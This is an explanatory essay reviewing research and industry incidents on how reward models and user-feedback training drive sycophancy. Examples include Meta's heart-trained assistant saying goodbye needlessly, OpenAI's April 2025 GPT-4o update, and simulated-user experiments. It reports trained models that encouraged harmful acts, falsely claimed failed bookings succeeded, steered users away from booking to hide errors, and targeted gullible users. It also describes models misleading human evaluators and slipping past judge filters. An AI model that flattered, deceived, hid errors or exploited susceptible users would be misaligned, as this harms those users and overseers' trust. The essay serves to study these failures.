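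Newer reward models vary widely in how often they favour a user's wrong suggestion over the correct answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) takes questions on which a reward model favours the correct answer, adds a user's wrong suggestion, and counts how often the model switches to it. Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the rate ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%. The model with the 11.7% rate had a rate of 51.0% on mathematics problems, so a low rate on one subject is a poor guide to the rate on another. Removing the internal direction associated with agreement cut one model's rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one test, but raised another model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7% on a different test.

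Shapira and colleagues measured whether public reward models score agreement with a user's false belief above correction, which should matter under their theory. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then split the questions by which kind of reply had the higher average score and applied best-of-N sampling to a separate policy. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

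This helps explain the mixed results for Claude 2, because a reward model can encourage agreement on some prompts and discourage it on others. The average score is a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh a lower average. Counting how often raters prefer agreement isn't enough either. Suppose an agreeing reply has a 60% chance of beating each of nine corrections and a 1% chance of beating a tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09), so weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

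Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't reliably remove the bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models preferred replies edited to be more sycophantic roughly half the time, about as often as people did, while language models acting as judges preferred them about 75–85% of the time. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model fitted to judgements by Google's Gemma model gave sycophancy a positive weight, although Gemma was following Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which discourage it. This reward model scored replies on a rubric of named behaviours, so its developers could see the unwanted weight and refit the model with a rule against positive weights on undesirable behaviours. A rubric also limits what a reward model can learn from information the rubric omits, which could include signs that a user is easy to flatter.

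Written instructions can introduce the bias without any approval labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values they expected to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. For each rubric, they trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps against a judge that used it, then did the same with rubrics that favoured the opposite values. Models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite ones. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions, so the result shows that a rubric can have this effect, but not how often one does by accident.

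### Evaluators misled after training

Hidden errors are harder to recognise in a reply than agreement is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training against a frozen reward model produces text that misleads people who had no part in labelling. Given questions about long passages, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and, separately, against one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. They then paid 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide within three minutes which answer was correct, with more pay for correct decisions.

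Training raised the rate at which evaluators accepted the model's answers by 9.4 percentage points with the Chatbot Arena reward and 6.0 with the other, but hardly improved the answers. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the acceptance rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other. The trained models picked out favourable evidence or made it up, and built consistent arguments for false conclusions.

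No live evaluator took part in the training, so the policy could not have earned reward by misleading one. It learned to write text that the reward models scored highly, and this text misled new readers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The effect would probably be smaller where checking is easy. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where approval rose by 14.3 points, but the reward there was a pair of simple tests chosen to imitate what evaluators check. Their result shows that a fixed substitute for human checking passed on the blind spots of that checking, but it isn't evidence about learned reward models.

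### Where preference models resist

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Anthropic paper, studied conversations with Claude that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or with value judgements and actions that weren't really their own. The paper calls this disempowerment potential. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

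Some transcripts also showed signs that the harm had occurred. Where users had come to act or judge against their own values, approval was well below average, because the signs often included regret, as when someone sent a message that Claude wrote and then wished she hadn't. Approval was above average where users had adopted a false belief. Ratings can reflect regret that users feel before rating the conversation, but users usually don't know when they believe something false. The ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how users would have rated a different reply, so they can't establish that users approved because of the harmful part.

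Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless text. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, though the grader that identified them was noisy, which could have hidden a small effect. On this evidence, the preference model neither amplified nor corrected for whatever users liked about disempowering conversations.

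Even where preference data favour sycophancy, they may not be its main source. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. Language models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, which could have introduced some of the bias. In all three models, the preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy, so the preference data did contain the bias,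 even if training on them added little.

### Is this an incentive or only a bias?

A critic could accept all this evidence and still deny that a frozen reward model gives any incentive to shape users. On this view, the model has a bias towards certain text, like a bias towards long replies, and calling this an incentive makes the problem sound more purposeful than it is.

By the proof for fixed-history training, nothing in training would change if every future user became immune to reassurance. But if the people who gave the labels in the restaurant example had been immune, 20 in 100 would have ended up confident whichever reply they read, and both replies would have had 40% approval and the same score. Reassurance is therefore rewarded because past replies changed the people who read them. The policy doesn't earn that reward by changing anyone now, which an incentive to shape the user would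 require, so the critic is right about the term.

If people grow tired of flattery, the frozen scores will still reward it, but developers can counter a known bias by changing the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement with false beliefs from increasing, which in the notation used here is β · log(m₁/m₀) when m₁ is larger. The same formula gives a penalty of 2.0 for flattering a susceptible user in the example. They haven't tested this correction in training, and it requires reliably detecting agreement, which is hard when a reply endorses a belief through tone or omission.

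Calling a reward model's tendency to favour flattery a bias does little to protect the user. The better the model predicts immediate approval, the more closely its ranking of single replies matches that of live raters from the same population. A perfect predictor would favour the same flattering reply as those raters for a susceptible user, and the reply would flatter her just as effectively. A score that responds to signs of susceptibility can pick out the people on whom flattery works, even if the model has no representation of the user's later state. This makes it different from a bias towards long replies, which doesn't pick out the people on whom length works.

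Live approval can reward a tactic that nobody has tried before, as soon as the policy produces it and it works, while a frozen reward model can do so only if the new text resembles something that earlier readers approved of. Freezing the reward model therefore limits the range of manipulation that training can reinforce, but the fabricated evidence in Wen and colleagues' experiment was within that range, and a penalty on agreement would not have applied to it.

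## What happened when companies trained on predicted user reactions?

Meta and OpenAI have both trained chat models partly on how ordinary users reacted to earlier replies, and both have published accounts of what went wrong. Meta describes its method in detail and gives numbers. OpenAI gives much less detail, but its account includes a decision to release a model because users liked it.

### Meta's model of heart reactions

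Users of the Meta AI assistant can leave a heart on a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues fitted a small Llama 3 model to predict which replies had received a heart, using a million logged replies, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They raised the share of hearted replies in this dataset to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. This makes its predicted probabilities far too high but hardly affects how it ranks replies, because it adds about the same amount to the log-odds of each one.

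They chose hearts over thumbs-up reactions partly because hearts were more closely associated with people continuing to use the assistant. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is weak evidence that hearts measure satisfaction, since someone who already likes the product will probably both leave hearts and come back. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average heart rate. Even if hearts themselves made people stay, the largest gain from training, which increased the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

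The policy was a larger Llama 3 model, trained on scores from the heart model and from two reward models fitted to paid annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). At each step it wrote four replies to a stored prompt, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one. Han and colleagues made three versions that differed only in the weight on the heart model's score, then randomly assigned live users to them, with at least a million prompts for each version.

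| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Live heart rate, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks but almost no change in length. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentage changes in a Bradley–Terry score mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 gives the baseline's reply a 56% chance of being preferred to the aggressive version's, which is a real loss but a smaller one than "16%" suggests.

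The heart model also scored some valid refusals too low, because people rarely leave a heart after a refusal, even when the assistant is right to refuse. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. This only partly worked, as safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. The heart model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and the team concluded it was probably useful only for improving tone.

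Separate rewards could not restrain the policy more because each one scored replies to its own set of prompts. Neither the helpfulness model nor the safety model scored replies to the prompts reserved for the hearts reward, so they could influence those replies only through what the policy had learned on other prompts. Adding a reward also reduces the existing rewards' share of the total weight. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7 in all three versions, but its share fell from 70% to 64% and then 54%.

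### Why farewells scored well

People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye to people who were not leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did.

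Messages containing "bye" could be twice as likely to get a heart even if the word itself had no effect on users. Suppose one message in ten goes to a user who is about to leave, and that these users give hearts to 0.28% of messages while everyone else gives them to 0.08%. The overall rate is then 0.1%, as in Meta's data. If 60% of the messages containing "bye" go to users who are about to leave, 0.2% of those messages will get hearts (0.6 × 0.28% + 0.4 × 0.08%), which is twice the average.

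With unlimited data, the reward model would not make this mistake. The earlier chat model based its replies only on the text of the conversation, so when conversations were identical, it was no more likely to say "bye" to users who secretly meant to leave. Comparing replies within identical conversations would therefore isolate the effect of the farewell. But long conversations are almost never identical, and the reward model had only about 100,000 hearted examples. It had to generalise from conversations that were only similar, and its training data probably included few farewells to people who had just said hello. In these unfamiliar cases it seems to have relied on the general association between farewells and hearts.

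The reassuring reply in the restaurant example scored well because it had made its readers confident, but "Bye" may have scored well only because of when it appeared. The labels record a heart in both cases, so they don't show which explanation is right.

Lowering the weight on hearts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells from the moderate version, but it still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. They suggest it would be better to count the heart score only when the reply also scores highly for helpfulness. That should stop mid-conversation farewells, since annotators would mark them down. It would do less to prevent warm replies with errors that annotators miss.

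### Did the policy change its users?

Training on a fixed history could not have rewarded the policy for changing anyone, but the policy did change what people did once it was released. The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million prompts, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. Because assignment was random, the difference came from the model.

The 95% interval for the effect runs from roughly 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and from 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, not individual prompts, and one enthusiastic user may send many prompts. The correct intervals are therefore probably wider, and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

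A higher rate of hearts per prompt also doesn't necessarily mean more hearts per user. Suppose a typical conversation has ten prompts and a 1% chance of ending with a heart, or 0.1% per prompt. If the model says goodbye early and cuts the conversation to eight prompts, the rate rises to 0.125% even if the chance of a heart stays at 1%. Han and colleagues don't say how much of the 28% increase came from shorter conversations, but a model that closes conversations and asks fewer questions could well shorten them.

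It is also possible that users felt happier or more attached to the assistant. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a reply seems most likely to affect how someone feels. But the experiment counted clicks, not mood or attachment, so it can't show whether users' feelings changed or they just received more of the messages that people like to react to with a heart.

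Across ten earlier models, the average predicted-heart score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live heart rate. Han and colleagues propose using the score to block releases that users would like less. However, none of those models had been trained to win hearts, and such a correlation can break down once a policy starts to exploit the score. In the two versions trained on hearts, the average prediction rose by 18% and 33%, while the live heart rate rose by 9.7% and 28%. The live gains were somewhat smaller, but the intervals are too wide to show that the prediction had become less accurate.

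The score still seems to have tracked users' reactions, since live users pressed the heart more often even though the policy said goodbye to people who were not leaving. A more accurate model of heart presses might have prevented some of the farewells, but it would still have rewarded whatever makes people press the heart.

### Why Meta's social chat team stopped at ranking

Nie and colleagues reported the same bias towards farewells in Meta's social characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They fitted separate models to five signals: whether the user wrote again, hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and written feedback. They judged these models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning and named four biases, but gave no measurements of them.

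They call the first delayed feedback. When the assistant asks what they mean, users often save the thumbs-up for the final answer. Suppose a clarifying question never gets a thumbs-up but leads to an answer that gets one 3% of the time, while a long answer based on a guess gets one 1% of the time. The question serves users better, but a model that scores each reply by itself will score the guess higher. One-step credit therefore removes the reward for asking a useful question.

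The second is ending bias. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the reward model learns to favour flattery. A continuation model, which predicts whether the user will write again, should have the opposite bias, because users tend not to reply to a farewell. Nie and colleagues eventually kept both models because, they said, these two performed most consistently. The two biases may also partly offset each other at the end of a conversation.

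The other two biases come from the conversation so far. The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a network can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the topic. It can also rely too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns. In either case the network looks accurate while learning little about which reply is better.

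Neither bias directly favours one reply over another when all the candidates answer the same stored prompt. If a romantic conversation adds 2.0 to every score, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. The topic can still affect the outcome if a reply changes what the conversation seems to be about, for example by answering an image request flirtatiously. The topic also matters when developers compare scores across conversations. Nie and colleagues found that choosing prompts with low average scores from their annotator preference model brought in four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because that model scored long conversations lower. A user's earlier satisfaction matters more when the policy gets credit over several turns, because the policy's own replies can then affect that satisfaction.

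The team's main reward came from the annotator preference model, whose raters ranked replies by how engaging they were. Version 12, released in November 2024, still failed. The model scored its reply above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from ordinary users, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. In a week-long live test, engagement depth, the average amount of activity among people who used the characters at all, fell by 2.9% (95% interval −5.6% to −0.2%). The share of days on which people used the characters hardly changed.

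Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable. They set a limit of 65% on future win rates, with 60% as the ideal. Their results don't fit this limit well, because versions 11 and 14 had win rates of 66.5% and 68.1% on user conversations and both clearly increased engagement. Unlike version 12, both also won more than half of the internal comparisons, so a gap between the user-conversation and internal win rates looks like the more useful warning. One failed version is too few to establish either rule.

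The model with the 70.7% win rate had learned from paid raters. Version 12's failure can easily be misread as a failure of user signals because Nie and colleagues cite it as one reason for not training directly on them. But the user-signal models did not clearly do better, as their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12 and so don't appear to have given any warning. Paid raters avoid the ending bias because they judge a reply whether or not someone was about to leave, but a policy can still over-optimise a model of their choices.

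In the end the team used the two user-signal models only to help rank candidate replies. For each stored conversation, a model writes several replies, and the highest-ranked one becomes a training example if it scores well enough. This limits how much a bias can grow in one round. If 1% of replies contain a needless farewell and the ranking picks the best of four, at most about 4% of the chosen replies can contain one, however much the scores favour farewells. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four, but repeated this for around 10,000 steps while the policy kept changing, so the bias could compound. Bias from ranking can also compound, though more slowly, when a company releases one version after another.

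Some unwanted habits can grow during training even when they are hidden from the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before scoring it, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns, and they now clean the stored conversations as well. Alternatively, the reward model may still have given higher scores to the enthusiastic wording that tends to come with emojis.

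### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. Users quickly complained that it praised everything they wrote. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

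Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour gave generally good results, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the update in small A/B tests, which give different users different versions. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

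*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

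Here users' habits could affect which model OpenAI chose, whatever kind of reward it had used in training. A company that chooses between candidate models partly by how many users come back every day will tend to pick one that creates or strengthens that habit. The measure isn't used as a training reward, and choosing from a handful of finished models has a much weaker influence than thousands of training steps. But a frozen reward model gives no protection against this influence, because the company compares the models after training, on live users.

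It is less clear what went wrong in training. OpenAI says that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, but it does not say how the signal was computed. OpenAI may have fitted a reward model to the thumbs data and then frozen it, as Meta did with hearts, or used the reactions more directly. The proof for fixed-history training would apply to the first method but not necessarily to the second.

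OpenAI's accounts don't make clear how new the practice was. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how OpenAI ordinarily teaches its models. The longer account, published a few days later, presents the thumbs signal as an addition. Willison (2025), commenting on the second account, was surprised that this appeared to be OpenAI's first such use of data it had been collecting for a couple of years.

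*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a newspaper report, covers GPT-4o's training more generally. In a passage quoted in ziyunli's notes on the article, people involved in the training say that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained on the users' choices. Early versions trained heavily on such signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. The passage doesn't link this method specifically to the April update.

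OpenAI also believes that several changes in the update, including the thumbs signal, memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI has not published its weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen with reward signals. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals score the flattering reply higher by 0.7 and 0.6. If developers add only one new signal, at 20% of the total weight, the candid reply still wins, by 0.18 or 0.20. If they add both at 20% each, the primary signal's share falls to 60% and the flattering reply wins by 0.02. Lowering the weight on each new signal would have been safe only if the developers had also tested the signals together.

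According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's account but can't be the whole explanation, because GG, the version restored after the failure, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the last couple of updates were sycophantic. If the thumbs signal was new in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic, perhaps an earlier use of users' preferences. OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

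After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results were good. Such tests would bear directly on the decision to launch, but they can catch only the kinds of sycophancy that someone has thought to measure. Pressure from users continued. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, and some people complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

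According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later said it had considered users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a friendlier style and adjust the warmth themselves, so the default no longer has to please everyone. This also leaves the choice to people who may already be attached to the warmer model. Fortune describes a small group of users who begged Altman not to shut GPT-4o down. One wrote that only this model had made them feel loved. This is evidence that the model affected some people strongly, but not that its training rewarded it for doing so.

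In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people weeks later could reveal regret that a thumbs-up doesn't capture. But the result would depend on how OpenAI measured satisfaction. Suppose half of all users normally return the next month, and one style of reply makes one user in ten so reliant on the assistant that their chance of returning is 90%. The overall return rate rises to 54%, so a reward model trained to predict whether users return will score that style higher.

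## How does this differ from training directly on users' feedback?

A developer could train the policy directly on users' reactions as they arrive, without a reward model. A reply could then earn reward by changing the user who rates it, so one would expect direct training to produce more manipulation. The main experiment on the subject produced a great deal of manipulation, but it used a fixed language model in place of live users, so its results are also evidence about frozen reward models.

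### What models learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the current model held a batch of conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top 1/16 of conversations by average rating counted as thumbs-up, and the bottom 1/16 as thumbs-down. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), an algorithm that learns from individual replies marked good or bad, then made the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The researchers repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

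| Setting | Turns | What the simulated user rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | Support for something harmful that the user wants to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking-assistance | 2 | Replies that mention no error | To claim that failed bookings had worked, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action-advice | 2 | The conversation after a harmful action that the user enjoyed | To leave out risks, so that more users took the action |
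| Political-questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour increase in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

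The simulations make users vulnerable by design. In conversations about overspending, the rater was told that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision. The booking tool always failed, and the harmful actions in the action-advice simulations always turned out to be enjoyable. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings does, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues claim only that a small minority plausibly would.

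### Finding the susceptible minority

In a second version of therapy-talk, most users gave high ratings to advice against the harmful behaviour, and as few as 2% gave high ratings to encouragement of it. The model still learned to encourage the 2%, while treating the others properly. It could tell the two groups apart by notes on each user's character, which described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

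The model learned to target susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. When the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to target the red group faster than it had with the original notes. As in the example of one susceptible user in five, a cue only has to correlate with the user's reaction. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. In another test, the two groups opened their conversations identically, so the model had to infer during the conversation which group the user belonged to. It was often wrong, but 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, against 20% of those with the others.

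Choosing only the extreme conversations helps rare behaviour spread. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) point out in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that each round took the 10 best of 160 conversations, all with different prompts. If 1% of the replies were harmful and all of these got top ratings, they would make up about 16% of the thumbs-up examples.

Eshuijs and colleagues instead used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt. They trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters on adapted versions of three of the settings, with half the users susceptible. Targeting still appeared, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in therapy-talk (rank correlation −0.84) and more in action-advice and political-questions (+0.81 and +0.72).

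Two differences between the settings seem to explain the reversal. Therapy-talk gives the model the role of a therapist and states the user's vulnerability outright, and larger models responded to both with more caution. In action-advice, the only cue was how much the user sought validation in their writing, and larger models were better at detecting and using it. Two models without safety training exploited therapy-talk users about as much as the smallest chat models did, despite being much larger. The protection in therapy-talk therefore came from safety training rather than size. Whether any of this holds for today's largest models is unknown.

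Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users to reason in writing before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug in question would kill him. They call this motivated reasoning, but warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so we can't conclude from the transcripts that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

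### Safety data and judge filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. The first mixed standard safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked. The scores had also hardly changed when the model learned to manipulate users, and when 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, they matched the untrained model's.

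Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, did find a modest effect. They trained a similar Llama model on conversations with simulated therapy clients, using the clients' own satisfaction scores. The model's deception rate on a separate benchmark was 27.9% when no clients were biased towards harmful advice, and 30.5% or 31.1%, depending on the training method, when 10% were. Both figures were slightly lower at 20% than at 10%, so the initial rise could be partly noise, but when all clients were biased the rates reached 36.5% and 32.2%.

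The second remedy was to use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and remove the ones it found harmful before training. Williams and colleagues tried giving it a plain question, a long list of principles and a five-point scale. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. The filters often reduced harm, but none was consistently the best.

In the booking-assistance task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice. The judge still let much of this behavior through, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception.

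In therapy-talk and political-questions, the conversations that passed the judge were far less harmful than the model's average. Yet a model trained only on these borderline conversations went on to produce plainly harmful ones. The ratings probably still favoured the more encouraging replies among those that passed, and the model continued in that direction until it produced replies the judge would have rejected. Filtering removes harmful conversations from the data but leaves the preference that produced them in the ratings. The same would be true if the ratings came from a reward model.

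### The simulated rater is itself a frozen model

The pseudocode in Williams and colleagues' appendix labels the source of user feedback "reward model R". The name fits because the rater is a language model with fixed weights that reads a conversation and returns a number. A reply can't change the rater's beliefs or mood, because the rater keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

The rater is also more consistent than a person. Williams and colleagues compute each score by averaging the numbers from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the rater gives each one, so chance doesn't affect the result. They ranked conversations by this score because the models they tried were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as real users do.

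Therapy-talk, in its main version, and political-questions last a single turn. A stored history goes in, the policy writes one reply, a fixed model scores it and the conversation ends. By the proof for fixed-history training, no reply could have earned anything by changing the user, and in this case there was no user to change. The policy learned to encourage drug use all the same. (In the two longer settings the simulated user's next message does depend on the policy's first reply.)

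Whether a reward model favours harmful replies depends on whether it reproduces the reactions of users who reward them, and freezing the model does not change that. A reward model that predicted approval perfectly would rank single replies as live users do, so training on either would favour the same policy, although only live training lets the policy affect its reward by changing the user's state. The two kinds of training can favour different policies only when the prediction is imperfect, when users change over time or when the reward covers later turns.

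The rater in the experiment had an advantage over a fitted reward model because its instructions stated what each user wanted. A reward model has to infer this from the conversation, as the policy does. In therapy-talk, the character notes would have been enough to infer it. In the test with identical openings, a reward model scoring the first reply could have learned only the average reaction of the two groups.

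A scorer that reproduces a susceptible user's reactions can reward harmless replies as well as harmful ones. Eshuijs and colleagues found that asking the user a question raised their simulated users' ratings in both advice settings, while cautious wording, refusals and referrals to a professional lowered them. Several larger models earned high ratings in therapy-talk with fairly harmless replies. Whether a model earned its ratings this way depended on what it was already inclined to say. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about training that directly rewards a change in belief, where the reward doesn't specify how to bring the change about.

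### Does a reward model weaken or strengthen a faint signal?

Real reactions are much rarer than simulated ratings. Meta's users left hearts on about one message in a thousand. At that rate, a batch of 160 replies would receive one heart about every six rounds. This arithmetic counts against the reward model's reputation as the safer choice, although one might expect an imprecise copy of a weak signal to be weaker still.

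Take the lowest and highest heart rates from Meta's live test, 0.100% and 0.128%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of messages needed in each group to tell them apart. With a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, the author's own calculation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00100 × 0.99900 + 0.00128 × 0.99872) / (0.00128 − 0.00100)²
≈ 7.85 × 0.002277 / 0.0000000784
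≈ 228,000

The expected counts for groups of that size are 228 and 292 hearts, and chance alone often shifts the gap between two such counts by 20 or 30. Meta's live test was several times larger, which was ample for comparing finished models. But running such a test at each training step to decide which of two phrasings to reinforce would be far too slow.

Training a reward model requires collecting this evidence only once. The 100,000 hearts in Meta's training data would have taken about 100 million messages to collect, enough for more than 200 such comparisons. The trained model can then score any number of new replies without more clicks from users.

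Suppose the reward model has learned the two rates exactly, and the policy writes two replies in the more popular style and two in the other. The predicted rates are 0.128%, 0.128%, 0.100% and 0.100%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it turns them into +1, +1, −1 and −1. It would give the same numbers if the first style had won ten times as many hearts. Meta's own method, which picks the highest-scoring of four replies, also depends only on the order of the scores.

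Suppose instead that four real users in the same situation each read one of the replies. About 99.5% of the time, none of them would leave a heart, so GRPO would have nothing to compare. When one did, it would be for the less popular style 44% of the time.

The amplification depends on how the developer scales the score. At the optimum of the training objective, with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 and no rescaling, the odds of the more popular style rise by only 0.3% if the reward is the predicted probability of a heart, but about twelvefold if it is the log-odds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments in which a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little between replies improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first few passes through the data, training on a proxy could even work better than training on the true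 reward. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

Direct training can also pick up faint effects. Over enough messages, its updates move the policy in the right direction on average, and the policy's weights combine evidence from many conversations just as a reward model's do. But direct training mostly uses each reaction once, to update the policy that produced the reply, whereas a developer can reuse the reward model's labels for as long as they seem relevant. A company with enough traffic could learn the same thing either way, but direct training would need far more reactions.

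All this assumes that the reward model has correctly learned which styles are popular. GRPO would give the same +1 to a style that the model wrongly scored as more popular, which is how needless farewells could spread through Meta's policy. The heart model scored a message that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. This suggests that it was accurate, but the two messages came from different conversations, so it could have done well on this test by recognising happy conversations.

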